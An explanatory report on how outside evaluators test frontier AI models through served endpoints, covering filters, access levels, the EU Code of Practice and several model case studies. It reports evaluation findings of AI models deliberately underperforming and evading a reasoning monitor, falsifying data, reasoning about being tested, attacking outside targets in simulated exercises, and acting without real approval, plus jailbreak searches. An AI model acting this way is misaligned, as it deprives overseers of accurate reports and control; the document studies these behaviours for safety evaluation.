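# What external evaluators test when they reach frontier AI models through served endpoints

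## The parts of a served model and the people who test it from outside

External evaluation is the testing of an AI company's models by outside organisations. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. It deals mainly with severe risks, such as models helping with biological weapons or computer attacks, or AI agents acting against the wishes of the people running them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) traces the company's use of external evaluation to the launch of GPT-4.

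Testers rarely get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which the developer keeps on its own servers. Instead, they get a served endpoint, an address that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. Software between the endpoint and the weights can change, block or replace an answer. A test score therefore reflects the model and this software together, and two endpoints with the same model name can produce different scores.

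### The evaluators and why they get an endpoint

Some evaluators belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as it is now called, has built up a testing team since November 2023 and tests models before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this work. The institute's American counterpart, now called CAISI, had pre-release testing in its mandate from the start, an early staff member told Lawfare.

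The rest are private organisations, each with a speciality:

- METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can finish by themselves and how far they could automate AI research. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that METR's findings on automated research agreed with its own assessment of low risk.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly working against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended.
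- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests biological knowledge and the safeguards around it.
- Irregular is a security company that sets models to attack real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it concluded that offensive use of that OpenAI model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened targets.
- Gray Swan builds automated attacks on AI systems, for example instructions hidden in a web page that turn an agent against its user.

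These groups depend on the companies they test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and doesn't make payment conditional on the result. Even so, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence. Companies also give access voluntarily, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out. Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5 but kept the next version, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

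*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers fear from giving outsiders deeper access to a model, such as its weights. Someone could steal the weights. Trade secrets could leak through carelessness, or because an outsider can work out parts of a model's internal design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. With an endpoint, the weights never leave the developer's servers, and the developer can switch access off.

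This arrangement limits what testers can find and repeat. Charnock and colleagues note that tests which only send requests and read outputs have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a secret trigger activates them. Testers also cannot keep a copy of the model, so they can repeat an experiment the following year only if the developer still serves the same version.

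### The path of a request

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, describes many of the parts that a request passes through. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Astra can find a flaw in a program. The tester's computer runs a scaffold, software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory, prompts and a loop. The scaffold writes the task and a list of available tools into a request and sends it with a key that identifies the tester's account.

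**Account check.** What a served model will do depends partly on the user's account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and looser restrictions, called Daybreak Blue, to security professionals it has vetted. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a security flaw is real by using it) under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Repeated attempts to build attacks can move an account into a more restrictive group. An evaluator's traffic looks much like an attacker's, so an evaluator on an ordinary account may be moved into that group without knowing it.

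**System prompt.** The system prompt contains instructions that the developer, or whoever builds the application, places before the user's message. OpenAI, for example, gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation. It tested the policy's effect on workplace tasks that it had designed to tempt models into mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. The policy reduced the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Because the effect varies between models, a tester cannot correct for a missing prompt by applying the same adjustment to every model's results.

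**Input filter.** A filter is a classifier, separate from the model's ordinary output, that can stop a request or an answer. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or computer security, then a slower reasoning model compares their content with a list of threats and blocks anything above a threshold.

Some services also run a **router**, software that selects which of several models answers a request. It may choose based on the request's difficulty or on cost, or send a flagged request to a weaker model.

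**Model.** The request now reaches a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved at some point in training. The checkpoint runs under settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. These settings can change the model's behaviour as well as the quality of its answers. When Apollo Research tested Astra, 41.1% of samples at the lower of the two reported effort levels included reasoning that it was probably in a test, compared with 50.6% at the maximum.

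**Output filters** check the model's answer on its way back to the tester. The division between input and output filters is only approximate, because some of OpenAI's classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and pause the text until a further check has finished. A separate monitor checks for agents that exceed their instructions, and its coverage depends on the endpoint the tester uses. For Astra, OpenAI runs this monitor on its newer Responses interface but not on Chat Completions. For some kinds of request on Responses, the monitor can only send an alert and cannot pause the conversation.

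The answer then goes back to the scaffold, which carries out any action it specifies and sends the result to the model as the next request. A long task repeats this cycle many times. If the tester uses a vendor harness (the scaffold in the developer's own product), it may add another check here. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for example, a second model can review a risky command and block it.

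The table shows who controls each part and what a tester sees under ordinary black-box access, Charnock and colleagues' term for sending requests and reading outputs without seeing the internals.

| Part | Who controls it | What the tester usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Account status | Developer | The access programme the tester joined, but not necessarily a risk flag |
| System prompt | Tester on a bare programming interface; developer in a finished product | The tester's own text; the developer's text only on disclosure |
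| Input and output filters | Developer | A block or an error, but not the thresholds |
| Router | Developer | At most a model name returned with the answer |
| Checkpoint | Developer | A name |
| Settings | Tester for some, developer for the rest | The tester's own choices, but not every server default |
| Scaffold | Tester, or developer for a vendor harness | The tester's own code; a vendor's code in part or not at all |

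Developers can reveal more than this, and evaluators negotiate widely different levels of access. They often negotiate for the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because users may see only a summary. Even the summary can be missing. OpenAI reports that this happened with up to 80% of summaries on long simulated cyberattacks during UK AISI's tests of Astra.

### What a score belongs to

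A configuration is everything that determines what answers a request: the checkpoint, system prompt, settings, filters, routing and scaffold. Account status doesn't need to be listed separately if the tester records its effects on these components. Developers sometimes use the word in the same way. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "two configurations of a new large language model", with extra safeguards on Fable 5.

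A score belongs to a configuration together with a set of tasks and a scoring rule. Call the configuration c, the set of n tasks T, and the rule r, which turns each attempt into a number from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). Then

score(c, T, r) = (1/n) × the sum, over every task t in T, of the average of r across c's attempts at t.

The formula uses an average because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. It does not include the model's name, which identifies at most one entry of c. Sometimes the name does not identify even that entry. OpenAI, for example, warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched.

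Two testers can report different scores for the same model and both be right. In an invented example, Ana puts 100 questions about laboratory work to a model called M through its public endpoint. The filters block 30 of them, and M answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. Ana counts blocked questions as failures and reports 56%. Ben uses an endpoint that is identical except that the filters are off. M gives the same answers to the 70 questions and gets 18 of the other 30 right, so Ben reports 74%. Ana's score measures what a member of the public would get from M, while Ben's measures what M can answer without the filters. If Ana had left out the blocked questions, her score would have been 56 out of 70, or 80%, which is higher than Ben's because the filters happened to block the harder questions.

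The scoring rule can matter as much in practice. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge that biological work requires, with an expert baseline of 80% as the warning line. Astra scored 63.33%. To get a cautious upper bound, OpenAI also scored the same answers with every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer counted as a success, which raised the score to 90.00%, above the warning line.

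Developers can also lose track of their own configurations. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because it had run the model with the wrong configuration.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Which configuration a tester should want depends on what the test is for.

A capability test measures what a model can do. The tester tries to remove whatever holds the model back and to draw out its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, which is called elicitation. SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities with the production filters off. In earlier work, OpenAI had biologists try out their own scenarios on a helpful-only variant, a version that follows instructions but lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Success in such a test is strong evidence that the model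 has the ability. In Irregular's count, for example, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra can do at least that much. Failure is weaker evidence, because a better scaffold or a longer run might bring out more, and OpenAI therefore treats its own capability results as a lower bound.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testing a stripped-down configuration can give misleading results, because small changes in the surroundings can change the behaviour. UK AISI gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000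 runs of a simulated research task, but did not draw strong conclusions from low rates like this one, because its testers had three days and the model's reasoning too often referred to being evaluated.

A safeguard test measures what a determined user can get out of the system despite refusals, filters and account checks, so it needs to run with the same protections that users will face. It also needs to measure how often the system refuses harmful requests and how often it allows harmless ones, because a system that refused everything would do perfectly on the first measure. In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

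The same tasks can serve more than one kind of test. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, which a model has to turn into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it as a capability test, though OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model could have seen old flaws in training. OpenAI then used the benchmark to test the safeguards, trying jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. None of them led to a qualifying exploit. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those.

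## Choosing what to test and getting the access it needs

Evaluators start with the claim that their result has to support, because it determines which version of the model they need. To show that the weights cannot do something, such as design a working exploit, they need the least restricted version they can get. To show that the model does not tend to do something, such as sabotage its user's work, they need the version that the developer will release. To show that users cannot get something out of the model, they need the whole product, including its safeguards.

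The versions differ in this way because only some results carry over from one to another. If a model writes a working exploit with every filter on, the weights evidently have that ability, so an unfiltered version could write one too. If the filtered model fails, however, the filters may be the cause. When an unfiltered model fails despite a serious effort to draw the ability out, adding filters will not make it succeed. Evidence about tendencies may not carry over in either direction, because training a model to stop refusing can also change what it chooses to do.

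Even when the claim is that a model cannot do something, testing more than one version is safer, because a helpful-only variant is not always the more capable one. When OpenAI had Astra predict how mutations would change a protein's function, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only variant 0.35, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, and each number it published comes from one of them. The ordinary pre-release checkpoint, with the production filters off, scored 57.8% on a set of virology questions. The helpful-only variant rebuilt biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their published performance. SecureBio measured refusal rates on a configuration with safeguards.

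European regulators also treat a model as a family of versions. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a way to comply. For risk assessment, the Code defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. In comparisons between models, the word means a single version.

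### Whether to test the least restricted version first

The main argument for starting with the least restricted version is that safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits on a commercial product may prevent evaluators from collecting enough samples for a statistically significant result. They also warn that if a company reports only results with safeguards on, its system will look less dangerous than it will be if someone finds a jailbreak after release.

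Starting with the unrestricted model can also save work. If it cannot help with a task, evaluators have little reason to spend days attacking the filters that block that task. If it can, they know which requests to try against the finished product. Findings about the weights also hold until the weights change, whereas findings about the finished product may become outdated whenever the developer adjusts the filters.

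There is also a case for testing only the released version. The public will never use the unrestricted version, so its score may overstate the harm they could do. The preamble to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with severe risks, supports looking at the whole system. It says developers should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, because both affect what the model does. Sharing an unrestricted version is also dangerous, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to carry out a cyberattack. And when an evaluator has only a few days, testing the unrestricted version leaves less time to test the one people will use.

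The point about public users is sound as long as the safeguards hold and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Someone who steals the weights faces no filters, and a test of the product alone doesn't cover that case. The danger of the unrestricted version is a reason to control who uses it and how, but the developer needs such a version for its own tests anyway. The shortage of time matters most to evaluators who study tendencies. Apollo Research, for example, had little to gain from a helpful-only version of Astra, and it tested what OpenAI describes as a near-final, representative version. For misuse risks, it is usually better to test the unrestricted version first, provided that the evaluator still has time to test the product.

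### Access to the model, information and time

Once evaluators know which version they need, they have to negotiate for it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for these requests, separating access to the model, information about it, and time.

Charnock and colleagues use the term "black-box access" for requests to a finished product, but also for access to checkpoints from different points in training, helpful-only variants, raw reasoning traces and the ability to switch filters off. The label describes how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see and doesn't specify how restricted the model is. Two evaluators can therefore both report black-box access even if one used a filtered endpoint and the other an unfiltered helpful-only variant with visible reasoning.

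Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and some control over the model. Evaluators may fine-tune it on their own data, change how it picks each word, or see what the filters decided about a request. They may also see log-probabilities, which express how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries on average, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). With log-probabilities, the evaluator could read the 0.1% directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the weights can do.

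White-box access lets evaluators read and change the model's internal activity and compute gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output. They can also fine-tune the model towards their own objective and test the filters separately from the model. Researchers have used these methods on models with public weights and found harmful behaviours that ordinary prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the methods on a closed model. A developer can offer these operations without handing over the weights, either through an endpoint or on its own premises.

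Access to information covers the training data, the deployment configuration, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. Even a small disclosure can change how an evaluator interprets a result. An evaluator who has the system prompt, for instance, can tell whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because its instructions prohibited the answer. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement was useful and did not reveal those results, but METR could not verify it.

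With one to three weeks, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious problems. More time lets them build new tests and scaffolds, fix errors and repeat runs.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including checkpoints, helpful-only variants, raw traces and switchable filters | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters |
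| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, outline of internal results, filter design and performance | Server settings, tool configurations, detailed test methods | Contents of datasets, scaffold design, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

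The levels are terms for describing access more than fixed packages, and a developer can offer a higher level on one dimension than on another. Extra access of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator has to collect, which helps when time is short. But a full description of the training data will not make a hidden backdoor easy to find from outputs alone.

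Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about how much time evaluators have at AL1. They write that it is too little to repeat tests or design new ones, yet AL1 includes at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere treat as enough for both. Their levels also leave out employee-like access, in which evaluators work inside the company.

AL1 is normally enough to show that a model can do something, but it often isn't enough to show that the model can't. If an attacker might fine-tune the model, either through a service offered to customers or with stolen weights, evaluators need to try fine-tuning too, which requires AL2.

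### What raw reasoning traces add

Raw traces matter to evaluators largely because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or withheld it. When OpenAI instructed its models to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An evaluator who saw only the answers could have mistaken the lower figure for the models' real ability.

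OpenAI then gave the reasoning to a monitor, a second model that looked for signs of deliberate failure. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol was told to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all the cases where the instruction to fail had turned a right answer into a wrong one. For Astra, it caught fewer than 11%. Incriminating reasoning from Astra is still strong evidence, but its absence is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong, at least when the model has a reason to hide something.

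Traces can also show what a model understood when it acted. In UK AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its raw reasoning showed that in some of these cases it had recognised the messages as automated. An evaluator who saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra mistook the messages for approval.

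A summary could easily leave out a detail like that, and it also hides how the model writes when it reasons. UK AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases. Evaluators who plan to rely on a model's reasoning need to know this, and they can learn it only from the raw text.

Lack of access to one model's reasoning traces can limit the study of the next model. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing and counted how often the model mentioned being evaluated. Apollo had never had access to the traces of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

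### What developers have granted

The *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compares the access that eight companies gave outside evaluators. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest pre-release access reported |
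|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than two weeks, at most three |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with filters off | More than three weeks, at most five |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated |
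| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No external testing mentioned | Not stated |

Charnock and colleagues would class everything in the middle column as black-box access. The table shows each company at its best, because the survey asked for the deepest access and the longest period that any evaluator received, and these may belong to different evaluators. xAI and Google DeepMind did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask those evaluators what access they had. OpenAI told the institute that the external tests of GPT-5 finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company, too late to inform the decision to use it there.

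Figures for individual evaluators are often lower. The blogger miclchen collected published testing times up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking only some of the entries. The table below shows some of these times and Apollo's time on Astra, as reported in OpenAI's system card.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Testing time |
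|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

In these figures, evaluators commonly get a few days, even for major releases. The figures do not establish a trend, because the evaluators and their methods differ and many developers publish no figure. The date access starts can also overstate the time available for testing, since an evaluator who receives a model a week before launch may have to report well before then.

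Short access periods have limited what evaluators could test and conclude. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo concluded that developing the experiments it needed would take too long and declined to give a formal assessment. During its work on Astra, UK AISI ran out of time to test whether monitors could follow the model's behaviour in long agent tasks. It relied on simpler tests and made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

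Some evaluators have received access beyond AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters to test, along with filter scores and details of the design. This additional access concerns the safeguards more than the model.

### What the EU Code asks for

The experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary, so it binds only the developers who sign it. Those developers promise in the European Commission's text to have independent outside evaluators test their models for severe risks. They may skip outside testing only if the new model is as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is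 acceptable.

Evaluators should get "adequate access", which includes, as appropriate, raw reasoning, activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant. They should also get relevant information, including the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power to repeat their runs. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' requests and the model's answers without permission. This protects the tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they keep no such records, while OpenAI offered to delete them on request where technically possible.

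The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement, which is stricter than the Code's wording. In the table of testing times above, GPT-5 comes closest to 20 business days. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 20 weekdays before the release and worked on it for three weeks.

The word "appropriate" also leaves much open to interpretation. The Code defines it in terms of best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum for a signatory. A stricter reader could object that the Code lists activations and gradients, which appear only at AL3, although the qualifier "as appropriate" applies to these too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the text allows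 such disagreements.

A longer testing period has to start earlier, and developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so a version handed over 20 business days earlier may differ too much from the one that ships. This matters more for claims about tendencies and safeguards, which depend on the final version, than for early warnings about capabilities. Claims about tendencies and safeguards therefore tend to get the shortest tests. Developers can reduce the problem by supplying an early checkpoint for the slow work and a late one for a final check. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates of GPT-5.

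### Why developers limit access

Deeper access gives evaluators more information that could leak. Besides the theft of weights and trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues point to what evaluators learn from their own work. Someone who has fine-tuned a model to misbehave, or studied its filters in detail, knows ways to defeat its safeguards. Developers may also fear embarrassment if alarming results become public.

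Staffing is a more ordinary constraint. Somebody has to set up restricted accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Few people may know how to do this, and a longer evaluation takes more of their time and can delay the launch.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record who looked at what, and each evaluator can receive only the information the work requires. A single contact person and a standard set of terms would save staff time. They conclude that AL2 is clearly within reach, and developers have offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling before.

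Those precedents mostly involve weaker models. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for computer security, and the company encrypted the checkpoints and tightened access to them even for its own staff. Someone who stole a key to an unfiltered Astra could do far more damage than with a key to a model from 2023. More capable models therefore need more thorough outside testing, but giving evaluators the access to do it is also more dangerous. Technical tools may eventually ease this conflict by letting evaluators run computations on a model without seeing confidential information about it, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

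Developers can give evaluators the access needed to test a particular claim. Before Astra's release, four private firms searched for jailbreaks in its safeguards. OpenAI gave them a testing interface that reported blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, so they could look for weak points much more systematically than an ordinary user could. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Because the firms could see more than an attacker would, this result is stronger evidence for the safeguards than the same result from testing the public product would have been.

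## Testing checkpoints and custom variants before release

If a developer keeps training a model after giving evaluators a checkpoint, the evaluators' score applies to weights that the public never gets, even if the released model has the same name. The score may also come from a custom variant, which the developer tuned for a particular purpose, such as doing well in a public ranking.

### What can change between the test and the release

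The developer may continue reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. This usually raises capability scores on tasks like the rewarded ones, so an early checkpoint tends to understate those abilities. The effect on the model's tendencies is harder to predict, because rewarding finished tasks can encourage shortcuts, but the developer may also penalise them. The model may also reason more about how its work will be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that this kind of reasoning increased during Mythos 5's training. If a later checkpoint behaves better in a test, that may be partly because it expects to be graded.

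Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid other unwanted behaviour. Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge usually fall afterwards, because the model declines some questions that it could still answer. The targeted behaviours should become rarer in situations that resemble the training, but nobody can predict whether they will become more or less common in unfamiliar ones.

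Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints, often by averaging them. A developer might merge a version that is good at programming with one that is good at conversation. The merged model may keep both strengths or lose some of each, so merging could strengthen or weaken any given capability or tendency.

Compression makes a model cheaper to serve. One common method, quantisation, stores each weight with less numerical precision. It usually reduces performance only slightly on short questions, but small errors can add up over a long agent task, so a capability score will probably stay the same or fall slightly. Its effect on the model's tendencies is uncertain.

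Product tuning adapts the model to a chat service or another application. It may make answers friendlier, which helps in tests where people vote for the answer they prefer. It may also make the model reason less or stop sooner, which lowers scores on hard problems. A lower score does not necessarily mean the model has lost the ability. When Anthropic measured how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, compared with 51-fold for the older Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, yet its best attempts came close to the best from Opus 4.7. These are separate releases, and Anthropic did not attribute the difference to product tuning, but two checkpoints of one model could differ in the same way.

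| Later change | Likely effect on capability scores | Likely effect on propensity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Up on tasks like the rewarded ones, uncertain elsewhere | Unknown |
| Safety training | Down where the model refuses, with little change in what it knows | Less of the targeted behaviour in familiar situations, unknown elsewhere |
| Merging | Unknown | Unknown |
| Compression | Unchanged or slightly down | Unknown |
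| Product tuning | Often down on hard problems, up in popularity votes | Unknown |

A developer may make several of these changes to the same checkpoint, and their effects can cancel out. Further reinforcement learning is the main risk to a claim that a model cannot do something, because the released model may succeed where the checkpoint failed. Any change in the table can undermine a claim about a model's tendencies.

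### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

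UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete "Cooling Tower". The report used the model's public name and did not mention that the institute had tested a particular checkpoint. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The institute noted that its estimates can change as much with later iterations of a model as with a new release.

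Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the nine successes on "The Last Ones" had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would have had six or more of them almost one time in five. But other tests also suggest a real improvement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend.

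Having two versions confused the public debate. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. Epoch AI concluded that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some published benchmark results came from the early checkpoint. The comparison changed once testers used the April version.

### What UK AISI and METR found in Claude Mythos 5

Two months later, UK AISI and METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, and again neither organisation identified the version it tested as final. Anthropic printed statements from both in its system card.

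UK AISI tested "early checkpoints" on three ranges and a set of narrower tasks. One new range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

| Range | Mythos 5, early checkpoints | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Doing Life" | Not completed; reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model | Not completed; slightly more steps on average |
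| "Cooling Tower" | Not completed; reached two of seven milestones in the industrial equipment | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

UK AISI judged that Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, could attack a small company network with weak security once it had a foothold inside. UK AISI drew no strong conclusion about attacks on industrial equipment. It warned that its test networks are small, that nobody defends them during the attack, and that the model is given its starting point and objective. The model would probably have done better with a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. In its statement, UK AISI did not estimate how the released model might differ from the early checkpoints.

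In Anthropic's own cyber tests, which used the final model with its safeguards off, Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview. On a set of Firefox flaws, for example, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. UK AISI, which tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, found the two models about equal. Mythos 5 may have improved between those checkpoints and the release, or writing an exploit for a known flaw may measure something different from crossing a network. Without a run of the final model on UK AISI's ranges, the published results can't show which explanation is right.

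METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 for a different risk, that the model could automate AI research. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research problem, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue.

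The tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion partly on its knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

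Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its conclusion that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. That is accurate, but METR's tests could hardly have contradicted a conclusion about the model's limits, because they did not reach those limits. METR also compared two unfinished models. If the early Mythos Preview was weaker at software tasks than the released version, as it was in cybersecurity, then Mythos 5's lead over the released version is smaller than its lead in METR's test.

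Readers of the system card cannot identify the checkpoints. In both statements, the name "Mythos 5" appears in square brackets, which normally means an editor has replaced the original wording, perhaps a code name. Anthropic did not describe what training came afterwards alongside either statement.

Anthropic's internal tests have a similar gap. The company ran most of its evaluations on the final model, but its biological and chemical red-teaming, in which experts tried to get dangerous help, mainly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic called the snapshot representative. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it had not directly compared the snapshot with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. OpenAI also used the word "representative" for the Astra version that Apollo Research tested. Readers can't tell from that word how a developer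 checked its belief that the versions were similar.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

The public version of a model can also score lower than the version testers saw. OpenAI previewed its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

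ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles outside the public set, with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle and about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

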